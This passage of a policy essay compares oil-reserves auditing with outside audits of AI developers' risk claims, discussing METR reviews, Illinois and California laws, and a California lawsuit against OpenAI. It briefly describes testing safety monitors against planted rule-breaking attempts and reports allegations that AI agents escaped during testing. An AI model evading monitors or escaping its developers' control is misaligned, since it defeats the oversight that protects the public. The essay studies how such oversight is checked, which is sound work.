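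Outside reviewers of AI developers have had fairly good access to raw data. When METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk from automated research, it saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The four developers in the February exercise gave METR their models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Reserves consultants often accept a client's data on costs and ownership without checking, so they have no great advantage here. But an oil company that publishes an audited figure must by law disclose how much of its reserves the audit covered, whereas AI developers negotiate access one agreement at a time.

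Liability is limited. Carahsoft puts the maximum fines in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, the same as in New York. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Act expressly rules out private lawsuits. Auditors in California will risk removal from the register and referral to the authorities. That may be a stronger threat to a small firm that only does audits than the fine is to its client.

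### Where the comparison is weakest

An obvious objection to treating risk estimates like reserves is that production eventually shows whether an oil company was right, while a risk estimate may never be tested, or may be tested only by an accident. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year and the true chance is 1 in 100. The chance of twenty years without a catastrophe would be 82%, compared with 98% if the developer were right. Twenty years without one would therefore give an investigator little evidence about which figure was correct.

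Shell's booking of gas from the Gorgon field was wrong even though the gas eventually reached a market. Reviewers found most of Shell's errors by comparing each booking with the definition of proved reserves, which they could do on the day of the report without waiting for production. An AI auditor can similarly check whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether its evidence supports its conclusion.

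Auditors can also split a risk estimate into parts and test some of them. A developer's case for safety might depend on a monitor that catches 99% of a model's attempts to break its rules. If testers plant 100 such attempts and the monitor misses six, the claim is almost certainly false, since a monitor that good would miss six or more in only about one such test in 2,000. METR has done an exercise of this kind with OpenAI, and the two have provisionally agreed on another. These tests cover only the attempts that testers think of, and a future model might try others.

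The second objection is that a reservoir stays the same between tests, while developers replace their models every few months and users find better harnesses for the old ones. Outside reviews already lag, and an Illinois audit could be a year behind. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research is dated 8 May and covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models (METR, 2026).

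Proved reserves, like AI risk estimates, depend on conditions, as the removals at Kearl showed. Investors can still use the figures because each has a date and a stated price, and a risk estimate could likewise include its date, model version and harness. Continuous access also removes much of the lag, as METR's staff at Anthropic can look at a new model while the company is still training it. A check on procedure stays valid longer than a check on a number, which favours Illinois's approach, although a company with good procedures can still reach the wrong answer.

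The last objection seems to me the most serious. Securities law protects investors, who know what they lost and can sue for it, as Shell's shareholders did, though they recovered only a small part of their losses. People harmed by an AI accident may never have dealt with the company. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, argued in Global Security Mag that models going rogue are a business risk, so the company's own interest should push it towards oversight. That is true of accidents that mainly hurt the company. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so investors have no financial reason to care whether an accident costs everyone else ten times that or a hundred.

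A state can sue on the public's behalf, as California is now doing. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He alleges that the company assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during its testing while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. An OpenAI spokesperson said that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

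If Bonta's argument succeeds, voluntary safety promises will have some legal force, because a company that breaks one may have deceived the public. A win might also lead companies to promise less. The Illinois Act limits that danger by requiring large developers to publish a framework and submit to an audit. By December, the suit had barely begun and the first audit was more than a year away.
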